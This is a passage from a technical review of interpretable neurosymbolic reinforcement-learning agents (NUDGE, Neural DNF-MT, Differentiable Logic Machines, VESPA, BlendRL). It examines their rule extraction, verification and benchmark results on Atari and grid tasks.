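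Delfosse and colleagues left the rules unchanged for GetOut+ and Loot-C. For 3Fishes-C, they replaced the predicate is_bigger with same_color, a change that a person can make in seconds and that has no obvious counterpart in a neural network's weights. Being able to make such an edit is the clearest practical benefit of readable rules in the paper. This repair was easy, though, because they had designed the change in the game and knew which concept no longer applied, so they did not have to discover a fault from the agent's behaviour.

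The comparison with PPO is also uneven because only NUDGE got help. A researcher could have helped PPO in a similar way by altering its input so that green fish appeared small and red ones large. If PPO had then recovered too, NUDGE's advantage would come from having an input with separate, meaningful properties rather than from the logic.

The swap would also not work on the 3Fishes rules in the paper's appendix. "Bigger" depends on the order of the two fish, so it can distinguish fish to eat from fish to flee, but "same colour" holds in either order. After the swap, a rule for fleeing would apply to exactly the fish that the agent should eat. Two other rules use is_smaller_than, which the swap does not change and which can never hold when all the fish are the same size. The agent that scored 3.26 therefore probably had different rules, or more edits than the paper describes.

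### Rules that contradict their names

The heads of the printed rules have names such as right_to_key, which Delfosse and colleagues added by hand to make the policies clearer. NUDGE needs only right(1) and right(2). The names fit the rules in GetOut, but several do not in 3Fishes. Four of the six rules are shown here without the atoms that identify O1 as the agent and O2 as another fish.

```
0.779  right_to_eat  :- is_bigger_than(O1,O2), on_left(O2,O1).
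0.581  left_to_eat   :- closeby(O1,O2), on_right(O1,O2).
0.601  up_to_eat     :- is_bigger_than(O2,O1), on_left(O2,O1).
0.445  down_to_dodge :- is_bigger_than(O2,O1), on_left(O2,O1).
```

Whether a rule contradicts its name can depend on the order of a predicate's arguments. on_left(A,B) naturally reads as "A is to the left of B", and all eight rules for moving left or right in GetOut and Loot make sense that way. Read the same way, the 3Fishes rule right_to_eat would send the agent away from a smaller fish on its left, and up_to_eat would apply to a fish too big to eat. But each game has its own predicate functions, so the order in 3Fishes could be the reverse.

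Other problems remain whichever order is correct. The last two rules have identical bodies, so the same situation is supposedly a reason both to eat a fish and to flee from it. At least one of the names must be wrong. A greedy agent would also almost never follow down_to_dodge, because up_to_eat applies to the same extent and has a higher weight. The first two rules have a similar conflict. If on_left and on_right take their arguments in the same order, both rules apply to a fish on the same side of the agent, so one of them moves the agent away from the fish it is supposed to eat. The rule left_to_eat also doesn't check the size of the fish.

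The search may not even have produced these rules. The list of predicates available to it in 3Fishes includes bigger_than but nothing for "smaller than", yet two of the printed rules contain is_smaller_than.

This is arguably a success for inspection. A careful reader can find these conflicts in the six rules in a few minutes, without running the game, but could not do the same with a neural network's weights. The conflicts may explain why NUDGE's return in 3Fishes was only 0.05, although nobody has corrected the rules and measured the return again.

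The less favourable reading is that the names hid the problem. Delfosse and colleagues present this list as an example of an interpretable policy and do not comment on the conflicts. A phrase like "up to eat" gives readers a plausible account of the agent's behaviour before they have looked at the conditions, and that account comes from the person who named the rule. Both readings seem partly right to me, because the rule bodies exposed the conflicts and the head names made them easier to overlook. Printing up(1) and down(1) instead would have removed the false explanations without affecting the agent.

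The predicate names in the rule bodies also need checking. In GetOut, have_key applies to the agent. In the Loot rules it applies to the chest, so it presumably means that the agent has the key to that chest, but the only way to be sure is to read the predicate function.

### Attributing a decision to atoms

A list of rules describes the policy in general. To explain a single decision, Delfosse and colleagues compute the gradient of each action's value with respect to each starting atom, which is possible because the whole calculation is differentiable. They treat atoms with a large gradient as the reasons for the action. In one GetOut state, the agent goes right, and the explanation is that it doesn't have the key and the key is to the right, because the atoms for these two facts have large gradients.

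With one-step rules, the gradient is easy to work out by hand. If we ignore soft-or, an action's value is the rule's weight times the values of its body atoms, w · v₁ · v₂ · … · v_L. The gradient for one atom is the same product without that atom's value. An example is the jump rule, which has a weight of 0.574, in a state where the enemy is far away. The atom values come from an illustration in the paper.

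| Atom | Value | Gradient for jumping |
|---|---|---|
| type(obj1,agent) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| type(obj2,enemy) | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| closeby(obj1,obj2) | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The atom that is almost false, "the enemy is close", has the largest gradient. A gradient measures how much the action's value would change if the atom changed, so here the largest one shows what is stopping the agent from jumping. This helps with debugging, but it would be a mistake to report "the enemy is close" as a reason for the agent's behavior. Looking only at the action the agent took makes this mistake less likely but still possible, because the least certain condition of a rule always gets the largest gradient.

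A common correction is to multiply each gradient by the atom's value, but here that gives 0.02 for all three atoms, which is the value of the rule. So for a policy with one-step rules, attribution adds little to knowing which rule had the highest value and how true each of its conditions was. It could be more useful for policies like the stacking program, where several rules lie between an observation and an action.

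Delfosse and colleagues applied the same method to a neural agent in the same state. The largest gradients were for the key's horizontal position (1.22) and horizontal velocity (1.21), the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10) and the door's horizontal position (0.77). They argue that the key's velocity is irrelevant and that the agent's own position should have ranked high, and conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations.

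NUDGE's explanation is easier to understand, but much of the difference comes from concepts that people gave to NUDGE and not to the other agent. The explanation could not have included the key's velocity, because none of NUDGE's predicates in GetOut refers to velocity. It did not need to include the agent's position, because the function for on_right already compares that position with the key's. The comparison also covers only one state.

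This comparison also doesn't show that NUDGE's explanation is more faithful. Both sets of gradients are exact derivatives of what each agent computes. If the network's output depends on the key's velocity, the odd explanation correctly describes an odd policy, and a developer could learn from it that the network may fail if the key ever moves. If the key never moves, the gradient describes a dependence that has no effect in the game. A developer could test whether the dependence is real by changing the velocity in the network's input and checking whether its actions change. The same kind of test would work on NUDGE's atoms.

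## Neural DNF-MT: turning a trained policy into an exact logic program

NUDGE agents lose much of their return when the weights are removed from their rules, so a reader needs the weights to predict what an agent will do. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) try to eliminate the weights by training a small network whose units resemble logical "and" and "or", then rounding it to a logic program that can replace it. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands", which is also the form of a list of rules with the same head.

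The network uses no templates or list of candidate rules, but it also has no objects or variables. Its inputs are a fixed list of features, such as "the agent is in cell 1", so a rule learned about one block would not carry over to another, unlike Jiang and Luo's rules. Each decision takes one pass through two layers, with no repeated chaining.

### Units that act as "and" and "or"

Truth values here run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). A unit with inputs xᵢ and trainable weights wᵢ computes

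y = tanh( Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β ), with β = δ · ( maxᵢ |wᵢ| − Σᵢ |wᵢ| )

and counts as true when y is above 0. A positive weight asks for a feature to be true, and a negative weight asks for it to be false. With δ = 1 the unit acts roughly as an "and", because the negative β cancels the sum unless nearly all the conditions hold. With δ = −1, β is positive and one strong condition is enough, so the unit acts as an "or". Training starts with δ at a tenth of its full size, since the network may learn no rules at all if the logical bias is at full strength from the beginning.

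The first layer consists of "and" units. The second has one "or" unit for each action, and a softmax over the sums inside those units gives the action probabilities. PPO trains the weights with an ordinary neural critic. Extra loss terms push the "and" outputs towards −1 or 1 and the "or" weights towards −6, 0 or 6. The tanh of 6 is 0.99999, so a weight of 6 is practically decisive. Another term pulls the truth value of each action's unit towards the action's probability, so if one action is nearly certain, only its unit should count as true.

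A unit whose weights are already −6, 0 or 6 is easy to convert by hand. Take an "and" unit with weights 6, −6 and 0, so that β = 6 − 12 = −6. If the first feature is true and the second false, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6. If one of these conditions fails the sum is −6, and if both fail it is −18. The unit is exactly this rule:

```
h :- a_1, not a_2.
```

The full version of *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) proves the general case. With k failed conditions, the sum is 6(1 − 2k), which is positive only when no condition fails. The proof also works in reverse, so a person can edit the program and load it back into the network.

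### Rounding the network

Trained weights are seldom exactly 0, 6 or −6. Baugh, Dickens and Russo first prune the network, deleting every connection whose removal has little or no effect on the agent's behaviour. They then choose a threshold τ, set weights with absolute value below τ to 0 and the others to 6 or −6, and prune again.

If the task has a best action in every state, Neural DNF-MT rounds both layers to get a deterministic logic program. If the agent has to randomize, the method rounds only the "and" layer. This gives a program in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, with one line of action probabilities for each combination of "and" units that can occur.

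The smallest example is a corridor of four cells in which the agent starts at the left end and has to reach the right end. In the second cell, moving left takes it right and vice versa. An agent that sees only the walls next to it cannot tell the second cell from the third, so it has to randomize there. One extracted program reads, in words:

- with a wall on the left only, go right with probability 0.959;
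- with no wall on either side, go left with probability 0.581.

Because the program is complete, its performance can be calculated. It takes an average of 9.3 steps from the starting cell, compared with 9 for the best possible policy with the same view of the corridor.

### Returns before and after

The table gives average returns. In the corridors, the reward is −1 per step. In Taxi, the agent fetches a passenger and drives them to a hotel. In Door Corridor, the agent has to open and pass through three doors. An encoder, a small network trained together with the policy, turns the agent's 3 × 3 view into true-or-false features.

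| Task | Ordinary network | Neural DNF-MT | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 4, cell known | −3.000 | −3.000 | −3.000 |
| Corridor of 4, walls only | −9.342 | −9.336 | −9.607 |
| Corridor of 5, walls only | −14.304 | −14.212 | −15.358 |
| Corridor of 11, walls only | −17.625 | −17.433 | −17.361 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.550 | 7.424 | 7.604 |
| Door Corridor | −8.000 | −8.000 | −8.000 |

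For the probabilistic programs, the last column comes from running the rounded network, whose action probabilities match the program's to three decimal places. ProbLog was too slow to run the programs directly, so in practice the network chooses the actions and the program is there for people to read. ProbLog took about two seconds per game of Blackjack, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for the network, and had not finished a single Taxi episode after 30 minutes.

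The loss is clearest in blackjack. The network's preferred action differed from a textbook strategy in 21% of states before rounding and 28% after. One extracted program has 37 rules and 201 lines of probabilities. The game has only about 280 positions in which the player must decide, so a table listing the action for each would be hardly any longer than the program.

On the Taxi task, PPO failed to train the logic network, so Baugh, Dickens and Russo trained it to imitate an ordinary network. After rounding, agents that always took the most probable action failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. These failures are a more serious problem than the average Taxi result suggests. Reading the program does not help explain them, because its input is a state number and some of its rules list well over a hundred states in which they do not apply.

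Door Corridor gives the best programs. Of 32 training runs, 6 never learned to finish, and 25 of the other 26 converted to crisp programs that take the fewest possible steps. One of them is three lines long:

```
action(turn_right) :- a_5, a_8.
action(forward)    :- a_2.
action(toggle)     :- a_3.
```

A search over the observations gives a possible meaning for each feature. For a_3 it is "there is a closed door one step ahead", which makes the last rule sensible. For a_2 it is "the top right corner of the view is a wall", which is an odd reason to go forward and presumably works because the corridor never changes.

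Baugh, Dickens and Russo also made two versions of the task in which the agent had to use its toggle action to finish, either in front of the goal or while standing on it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed both. They edited the rules by hand and loaded them back into the neural DNF-MT model, which then finished both versions in the fewest steps without retraining. As with the predicate swap in NUDGE, they knew in advance what had changed. The edits also use encoder features that the original program doesn't mention, so they couldn't have written them from the program alone.

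### Why rounding changes decisions

The one run that failed to convert shows what goes wrong. Its "or" unit for toggling a door has weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three "and" units, so β = 2.05. In one state those units output −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, and the sum is

1.29 × (−0.51) + 0.76 × 0.92 + 4.33 × (−0.78) + 2.05 = −1.29

Before rounding, the unit is false and the agent correctly turns right. Rounding changes the weights to 6, 6 and 6, the outputs to −1, 1 and −1, and β to 12. The sum becomes 6, so the program now calls for turning and toggling at once. The second condition's weight was too small to trigger toggling on its own, but rounding made it equal to the others.

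Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, repair this for the "and" layer by splitting a unit into several rules. When every input is fully true or false, an "and" unit is true exactly when the absolute weights of its failed conditions add up to less than half the largest absolute weight. In their example, the weights are −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, so the limit is 3. The unit stays true if one of the three conditions with weight ±2 fails, but not if two of them fail or if either condition with weight −6 fails. It is therefore true for 4 of the 32 possible inputs. Rounding produces a single rule that requires all five conditions, so it holds for only one of those four. Three rules, each leaving out a different condition with weight ±2, reproduce the unit exactly.

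On a mushroom classification task, rounding lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by 0.316, and splitting by 0.029. Splitting did better on nine of ten datasets. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, and Baugh, Perreault and colleagues tested it only on classification. They still round the "or" layer, which is where the door agent failed.

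### Choosing predicates instead of rules

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, keep objects and variables and still aim for a crisp program. Their network has several layers of "and" and "or" modules, each of which builds new predicates from those in the layer below. ∂ILP puts a weight on every complete candidate rule. Here, each position in a rule body has its own softmax over the available predicates:

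new predicate = ( Σ_P w_P · P ) × ( Σ_P w′_P · P )

With 50 predicates to choose from, this takes 100 weights, whereas one weight for every pair would take 1,225.

Zimmer and colleagues add random noise to the softmax and gradually lower its temperature so that the weights concentrate on definite choices. They also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. After training, they keep only the predicate with the largest weight in each position. On a set of supervised tasks, 95% of runs gave a perfect crisp program, compared with 58% without the noise.

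In a block world where the agent has to put a particular block on another, the learned program simplifies to one rule:

Move(a,b) ← (OnGoal(a,b) or IsFloor(b)) and not On(a,b) and Top(a)

The agent moves any uncovered block to the floor or to its goal. Several moves usually qualify, and the agent picks one at random, so even an exact logic program does not fully determine the agent's actions.

The crisp policies solved every test instance in three block tasks and in sorting, but finding the shortest path through a graph was harder. Zimmer and colleagues trained on small graphs first and then on larger ones. A network that had already converged on definite predicates could hardly learn anything more, while one that had not was hard to make crisp later. They therefore stacked several networks, making each one crisp and freezing it before training the next. The stack solved 72.8% of graphs with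 10 nodes and 24.4% of those with 50, while the version that stayed soft solved all of them. In the hardest block task, they obtained a crisp policy only by training it to imitate a teacher.

### Evolving rules that are crisp from the start

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) avoids the conversion by keeping its rules discrete throughout. The system starts with an empty rule list and an untrained image network. In each generation, it produces offspring that copy the list, add a random rule, or add a shortened version of the newest rule. It then trains each offspring's network by working backwards from the correct answer to the image readings that would have led to it under the rules. It keeps one offspring that compares well with its parent and repeats the process.

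Later rules override earlier ones, so their order can set priorities without weights. In 150 runs with 30 hidden rule lists, median accuracy was close to 100%, but the method used much more computation than an ordinary network.

Thoma and colleagues use the word "policy" for a rule list that labels sequences of handwritten digits. The list does not choose actions, and its rules do not chain. The method has not been tested on tasks where rewards arrive many steps after the actions that earned them.

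### What a crisp program allows

A developer can check every case of a crisp program. The door program above uses four features, which can combine in 16 ways. It selects exactly one action in 7 of these combinations, several in 6 and none in 3. Some of the nine combinations without a single action cannot occur (under the definitions found for them, a_3 and a_5 are never both true), and the agent evidently encounters none of the nine in its own corridor. Before using the agent in another corridor, a developer can use the list to see which combinations to rule out. Such a list would be of little use for NUDGE, because its softmax gives every action some probability in every state.

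With a model of the environment, a developer can also prove what will happen over many steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision trees, in which every path from the root to a leaf is a crisp rule such as "if the pole leans right by more than this angle, push right". The method starts with a box that contains all possible starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action. For each piece, it then computes a new box guaranteed to contain every state the agent could reach one step later, checks whether that box overlaps any unsafe states, and repeats the process.

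In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Several of the trees earned nearly the maximum return, but König and colleagues could not verify any of these for the full 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. They then trained the trees further, starting half the episodes from the regions where the proof had failed. This raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. In MountainCarContinuous, a car must rock its way out of a valley. There, in 53 of 60 runs, the same procedure turned a failing policy into one proved to reach the goal within 200 steps.

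A "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm because the boxes can include states that never occur. The tree verified for 27 steps might therefore never drop the pole. The method also requires exact knowledge of the environment, with no randomness. The computation it needs grows with the size of the tree, the number of state variables and the number of steps, and both test problems are small.

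Some neural policies can be checked exhaustively without a crisp program. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) verifies small neural policies by computing the network's action in every state the agent can reach. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the agent meets a stated requirement. In one run, editing a network to match a set of optimal actions raised its agreement with them to 98.4%, but the check revealed that the edit had broken a safety requirement about fuel. This approach works when the states can be listed one by one. CartPole's states are continuous, and König and colleagues can cover infinitely many at once only because each leaf of the tree prescribes one action for a whole region.

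The value of a proof depends on its assumptions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that most methods reason about a simplified version of the loop between policy and environment, so the meaning of a guarantee depends on what the simplification keeps. The choice of property matters just as much. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write readable Python programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill, then used an automatic theorem prover to prove key safety properties for all 174. The program with the highest reward still stalled under operating conditions outside the range used in the search, because no property required it to make progress. The properties also covered only the program's actions, not the resulting forces, and within the search range it exceeded force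 or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller.

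## BlendRL: a logic policy and a neural policy in one agent

Baugh, Dickens and Russo removed the soft parts of a trained policy until only rules remained. In BlendRL, by contrast, Shindo and colleagues let a rule-based policy and an ordinary neural network control the same agent, and used a second set of rules to decide how much each one contributes.

BlendRL was designed for Atari games that need both a sensible route and quick reactions. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a captive joey at the top of the screen, while monkeys approach and throw coconuts. A rule can easily describe the way to the next ladder, but the exact moment to punch a monkey is harder to describe. In Seaquest, the submarine collects divers and surfaces for air, and has to shoot sharks and enemy submarines on the way. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs towards a princess and jumps over rolling barrels.

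### Two policies and a blending weight

The neural part sees the last four frames of the game, and the logic part sees a list of objects. Each gives a probability for every action, and the agent samples its action from the mixture

π(a|s) = β · π_neural(a|s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a|s)

where β is the blending weight. The agent's probability for an action differs from the logic policy's by β · (π_neural − π_logic), so the difference is never larger than β. If β is 0.1, someone who can work out what the rules recommend knows every action probability to within 0.1. If β is 0.9, the rules say very little about what the agent will do.

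Blending rules determine β in each state. A trained Kangaroo agent has three:

| Condition | Part that the rule favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A monkey is close to the player | neural | 0.78 |
| A coconut is close to the player | neural | 0.51 |
| Nothing is around the player | logic | 0.11 |

The differentiable reasoner evaluates them in the same way as action rules, so PPO can train their weights together with the two policies.

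The rules show when control shifts towards the network, but not by how much. Shindo and colleagues don't give the formula that turns the values of "neural" and "logic" into β. Ye and colleagues use a softmax for the similar component in H2RL. Dividing each value by the sum of both would be another natural choice, and the two formulas produce very different agents.

| Situation | Neural value | Logic value | β by softmax | β by division |
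|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monkey is close | 0.78 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Nothing is around | 0 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0 |

With the softmax, the network would still have almost half of the control even when nothing is around. The BlendRL paper describes β as close to 0 in some states and close to 1 in others. A plain softmax of two values between 0 and 1 stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the program may rescale the values first.

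Training could also settle on one part and ignore the other. To discourage this, Shindo and colleagues add a small bonus for the entropy of the blending weight:

R = −β ln β − (1 − β) ln(1 − β)

The entropy bonus is 0 when one part has all the control and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at β = 0.5. BlendRL multiplies it by 0.01, so its effect is modest. But the bonus applies to each state separately, so an agent that gave the rules full control in half of the states and the network full control in the other half would get no bonus, even though it used both parts equally. The bonus therefore discourages clear hand-overs, which a reader would want. Computing the entropy of the average β over many states would keep both parts in use without this drawback.

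Shindo and colleagues also mention a rigid version, in which the network alone chooses the action when β is above 0.5 and the rules alone choose it otherwise, so it would be clear which of the two produced each action.

### Inference on a graph

NUDGE's reasoner reserves memory for every pair of a ground rule and a ground atom, including the many pairs in which the rule cannot derive the atom. BlendRL stores only the actual connections between atoms and rules, in a graph with one node for each ground atom and one for each ground rule body. Edges run from each atom in a rule body to the node for that body, and from that node to the atom in the rule's head.

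An inference step, which Shindo and colleagues call message passing, sends values along these edges from atoms to bodies and then from bodies to heads. It uses the same product and soft-or as NUDGE's reasoner, but gives each rule a single weight instead of a share in several slots.

The three Kangaroo rules all require the player and a ladder to be on the same floor. The player should then go up if it is on the ladder, right if it is to the left of the ladder, and left if it is to the right.

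The paper's example has one ladder. The atom same_floor has the value 0.9, on_ladder has 0.3, and the atom for the player's side of the ladder has 0.8. The body of the rule for going up therefore has the value 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the body of the rule for going right has 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A softmax over these two values gives a probability of 0.39 for going up and 0.61 for going right. The example treats every rule weight as 1. With the trained weights of 0.73 and 0.74, the probabilities would be 0.42 and 0.58.

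The example also contains a slip. It assigns 0.8 to right_of(player, ladder1), which under the printed rules is a reason to go left. The calculation makes sense only if the atom is left_of.

As in NUDGE, the softmax spreads the logic policy's probability over several actions. If "left" enters the softmax with a value of 0, the probability of going right drops to 0.47. This matters in a mixture because a trained network can concentrate its probability much more on one action. Suppose β is 0.4 and the network gives punching a probability of 0.95 and going right a probability of 0. The agent then punches with a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and goes right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.28. Punching is the most likely action because of the network, even though the rules have the larger weight.

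The graph saves a great deal of memory. With three ladders, the three rules have 9 ground instances, and there are 12 state atoms and 3 action atoms. The older method would store 9 × 15 = 135 pairings, while the graph has 9 + 15 = 24 nodes. With 30 ladders, the numbers are 11,070 and 213. (A rule with many variables can still have an enormous number of ground instances, and the graph needs a node for each.)

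Training runs many copies of a game at once, so memory limits how much varied experience goes into each update. On a 40 GB GPU, the older method could handle at most 100 copies of Seaquest, while the graph could handle more than 500. Shindo and colleagues report that the increase improved performance significantly, and they call memory efficiency the key to successful training.

### Who wrote the rules

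The language model GPT-4o produced the rules, and Shindo and colleagues say this removes the need for an expert to supply them. But people had already worked out the strategy and put it in the prompts. For each of the three Kangaroo rules, the prompt contains an English sentence with the same conditions and action, which GPT-4o translated into logical notation. The blending rules also began as English sentences, such as "If a monkey or coconut is close by, use the neural agent."

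Surfacing for air in Seaquest is a partial exception. The final policy has a rule for it, but the printed prompt for action rules doesn't mention it. The instruction to surface appears in a separate prompt used to have GPT-4o propose predicates.

Another experiment confirms that GPT-4o acted mainly as a translator. Shindo and colleagues varied the example rules in the prompt and counted how many of ten attempts produced the intended policy.

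| Example rules in the prompt | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good rules from NUDGE | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three deliberately poor rules | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One poor rule | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the poor rules told the agent to go right whenever an enemy was close. Such examples could only have taught GPT-4o the format, so the strategy must have come from the English sentences. This is still useful because someone can describe a strategy in English without knowing logic programming. The rules are also easy to check against the sentences they came from. Training then set the weights but could not add or change a condition.

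It is less clear who wrote the predicate functions. The BlendRL paper credits GPT-4o with these too. But Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in their paper on GRAIL, a later system that learns its predicate functions, say that human experts hand-crafted BlendRL's functions. They also tested functions taken directly from language models. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the average return was 3,683 with BlendRL's functions, 1,112 with GPT-4o's and 910 with Claude's. People therefore probably wrote or revised BlendRL's functions.

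Some of the functions printed in the BlendRL paper would need revision. The one for "close by" applies a sigmoid to the distance between two objects, which gives 0.5 when they touch and almost 1 when they are far apart. Taken literally, it would make "a monkey is close" true whenever a monkey is anywhere on the screen. The function for "all six divers collected" gives 1 when six divers are on board, but it gives 0.54 when there are none. The printed code may be a simplified version of what the agents used.

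### Scores against other agents

Shindo and colleagues report scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human play. SCoBots, INTERPRETER and INSIGHT are other agents with symbolic components.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| Jiang and Luo's method | 111.2 | −3.3 | 0.4 |
| NUDGE | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
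| SCoBots | 149.7 | 52.2 | 5.8 |
| INTERPRETER | 64.4 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| INSIGHT | – | 58.2 | – |
| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

BlendRL scores highest in every game, but its Kangaroo score overstates its lead over human players. Shindo and colleagues left Seaquest unchanged, but in Kangaroo they removed the falling coconuts, randomized the starting position and repeated the first stage. The human score presumably comes from the original game.

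NUDGE used the same rules as BlendRL in this comparison. The rules contained nothing about punching monkeys, shooting or jumping over barrels. This omission was deliberate, to test whether the network could fill such gaps. The difference between the two agents shows that it could, but not how well an agent would do with a fuller set of rules and no network.

Shindo and colleagues then tested trained agents in easier versions of the games, without the enemies or barrels. PPO's return was 0 in all three games, which suggests that it had learned only to fight. In Seaquest, they had already seen PPO shoot sharks without refilling its oxygen. BlendRL's returns (± standard deviation) were 187 ± 120 in Kangaroo, 113 ± 106 in Seaquest and 263 ± 124 in Donkey Kong. This was mostly a test of the hand-described rules, since the changes removed the dangers that the rules don't cover.

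The agents were much less robust to missing objects. In the main experiments, a program read the list of objects from the game's memory. Hiding each object with a probability between 10% and 50% lowered the returns considerably, partly because the blending rules cannot shift control to the neural policy if an enemy is missing from the list.

In another test, a neural network replaced the blending rules and computed β from the pixels. The return fell from 186 to 91.6 in Kangaroo and from 39.9 to 17.8 in Seaquest, so the readable version also performed better. These returns are much smaller than BlendRL's raw scores in the main results, which were 12,619 in Kangaroo and 4,204 in Seaquest, most likely because they count rescaled training rewards. If so, only the ratio between the two versions is informative.

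### Two later evaluations

Ye and colleagues trained BlendRL as a baseline for H2RL. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Rößler, 2025), the master's thesis behind GRAIL, also includes BlendRL results for comparison. Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-authored the BlendRL, GRAIL and H2RL papers, so none of these results comes from an independent group. The table gives raw scores.

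| Game | Agent | BlendRL paper | Thesis behind GRAIL | H2RL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | BlendRL | 12,619 | 5,925 | 1,482 |
| Kangaroo | PPO | 790 | 2,589 | 14,592 |
| Seaquest | BlendRL | 4,204 | 4,706 | 117 |
| Seaquest | PPO | 837 | 2,216 | 3,247 |
| Donkey Kong | BlendRL | 3,541 | – | 85 |
| Donkey Kong | PPO | 2,080 | – | 4,536 |

The two agents' ranking is reversed in the last column. BlendRL scored 117 in Seaquest, below the roughly 216 for random play. With β fixed at 1, BlendRL would be an ordinary PPO agent, so the hybrid did far worse than its neural policy could do alone.

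The Kangaroo scores are hard to compare because the games differed. Rößler started each episode on the middle or upper floor, closer to the joey, while Ye and colleagues mention only that the game stayed on its first level. NUDGE's score also fell, from 3,058 in the BlendRL paper to 404 in Ye and colleagues' paper. NUDGE has no network, so something besides the training of BlendRL's network must have changed.

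In Seaquest, NUDGE scored 64 in one paper and 63 in the other, so the hybrid's training is a more likely cause there. The original agents trained for 20 million steps on 512 parallel copies of the game. Ye and colleagues trained for 40 million steps, but on only 128 copies, close to the number that the older reasoner could handle. They gave all agents the same settings, which is fair in one sense but may have put BlendRL at a disadvantage because it had gained so much from running more copies. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the number of copies.

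The score of 4,706 in the thesis does little to settle the matter. Rößler attributes it to "the original BlendRL agent" and gives no standard deviation, unlike for the newly trained agents, so it may well come from an existing agent. That would confirm that a good BlendRL agent exists, but not that the training method reliably produces one.

### High scores without rescued divers

Rößler also counted how often agents reached each game's main goal. In Kangaroo, BlendRL reached the joey 3.48 times per episode. In Seaquest, it scored high but never rescued all six divers. In *GRAIL*, Shindo and colleagues use the same result to argue that an agent can earn a high return without meaningfully completing the task.

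Someone who read the Seaquest policy would have expected otherwise, because four of its six rules send the submarine towards a diver and a fifth sends it to the surface once it has collected six divers. The count does not record pickups of fewer than six divers, so the agent may have made some. The rules themselves can do the task. With the enemies removed and the network switched off, the logic policy reached the rescue goal about 20 times per episode.

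The fault more likely lies in the hand-over. The BlendRL paper prints five blending rules for a trained Seaquest agent:

| Condition | Part that the rule favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is close | neural | 0.98 |
| A missile is close | neural | 0.74 |
| A diver is visible | logic | 0.02 |
| Oxygen is low | logic | 0.02 |
| All six divers are on board | logic | 1.0 |

After training, the rule that gives the logic policy control when a diver is visible has almost no effect. The logic policy is strongly favored only when six divers are already on board, and the agent may never reach that point if the neural policy doesn't collect them. Low oxygen also has almost no effect on which policy takes control, so if the submarine is running out of air near a shark, the neural policy decides whether it surfaces. A careful reader could have predicted trouble from these five rules without watching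 the agent play.

The rule about close enemies may also apply far more often than it seems to. In *GRAIL*, Shindo and colleagues mapped the output of BlendRL's function for close_by_enemy in Seaquest and found it nearly uniform across the screen. The printed function for "close by" would produce much the same map. The agent would then use the network whenever there is an enemy, which would leave little time for fetching divers. In Kangaroo, according to Rößler, BlendRL's function requires the monkey to be near the player and on the same floor, and the agent does reach its goal in that game. This fits the explanation but does not prove it. Narrowing the Seaquest function and counting the rescues again would test it.

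The neural policy also took over in the hybrids that Rößler trained with learned predicate functions. In Kangaroo, the weight of the rule that gives control to the logic policy fell to 0.01. The agents moved to the right edge of the screen and waited there to punch monkeys, and they seldom reached the joey.

### After the hand-over

Shindo and colleagues accept that the neural part is less interpretable, but argue that an agent without suitable concepts needs it. They also argue that reactions involving subtle movements are difficult, if not impossible, to write as rules. Lining up with a shark and timing a punch are plausible examples.

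The BlendRL experiments don't settle how much of what the neural network does could be done with rules, because they don't include a NUDGE agent with rules for shooting, punching and jumping. A rule such as "fire if an enemy is at the same depth" would be easy to write, and Ye and colleagues use such a condition in their rules for Seaquest. INSIGHT, which distils a neural policy into equations, got a raw score of 2,666 in Seaquest, well below BlendRL's 4,204 but far above NUDGE's 64.

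BlendRL also relies on the neural policy when mistakes do the most harm. The rules govern the walk to the ladder, and the network takes over when a monkey or a shark is close. Shindo and colleagues motivate the design with a self-driving car that can replan on an empty motorway but has to react quickly in heavy traffic. Someone overseeing such a car could read its policy for the empty road and tell when that policy stopped applying, but could not read its policy for heavy traffic.

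When the neural policy is in control, BlendRL's importance maps show which parts of the image most affected the network's output. In the published examples, the maps are noisy but pick out relevant objects, such as a monkey that is missing from the logic policy's explanation. A map can reveal that a threat had little effect on the output, but it doesn't show whether the agent will punch, duck or run, or what it would do if the monkey were slightly further away.

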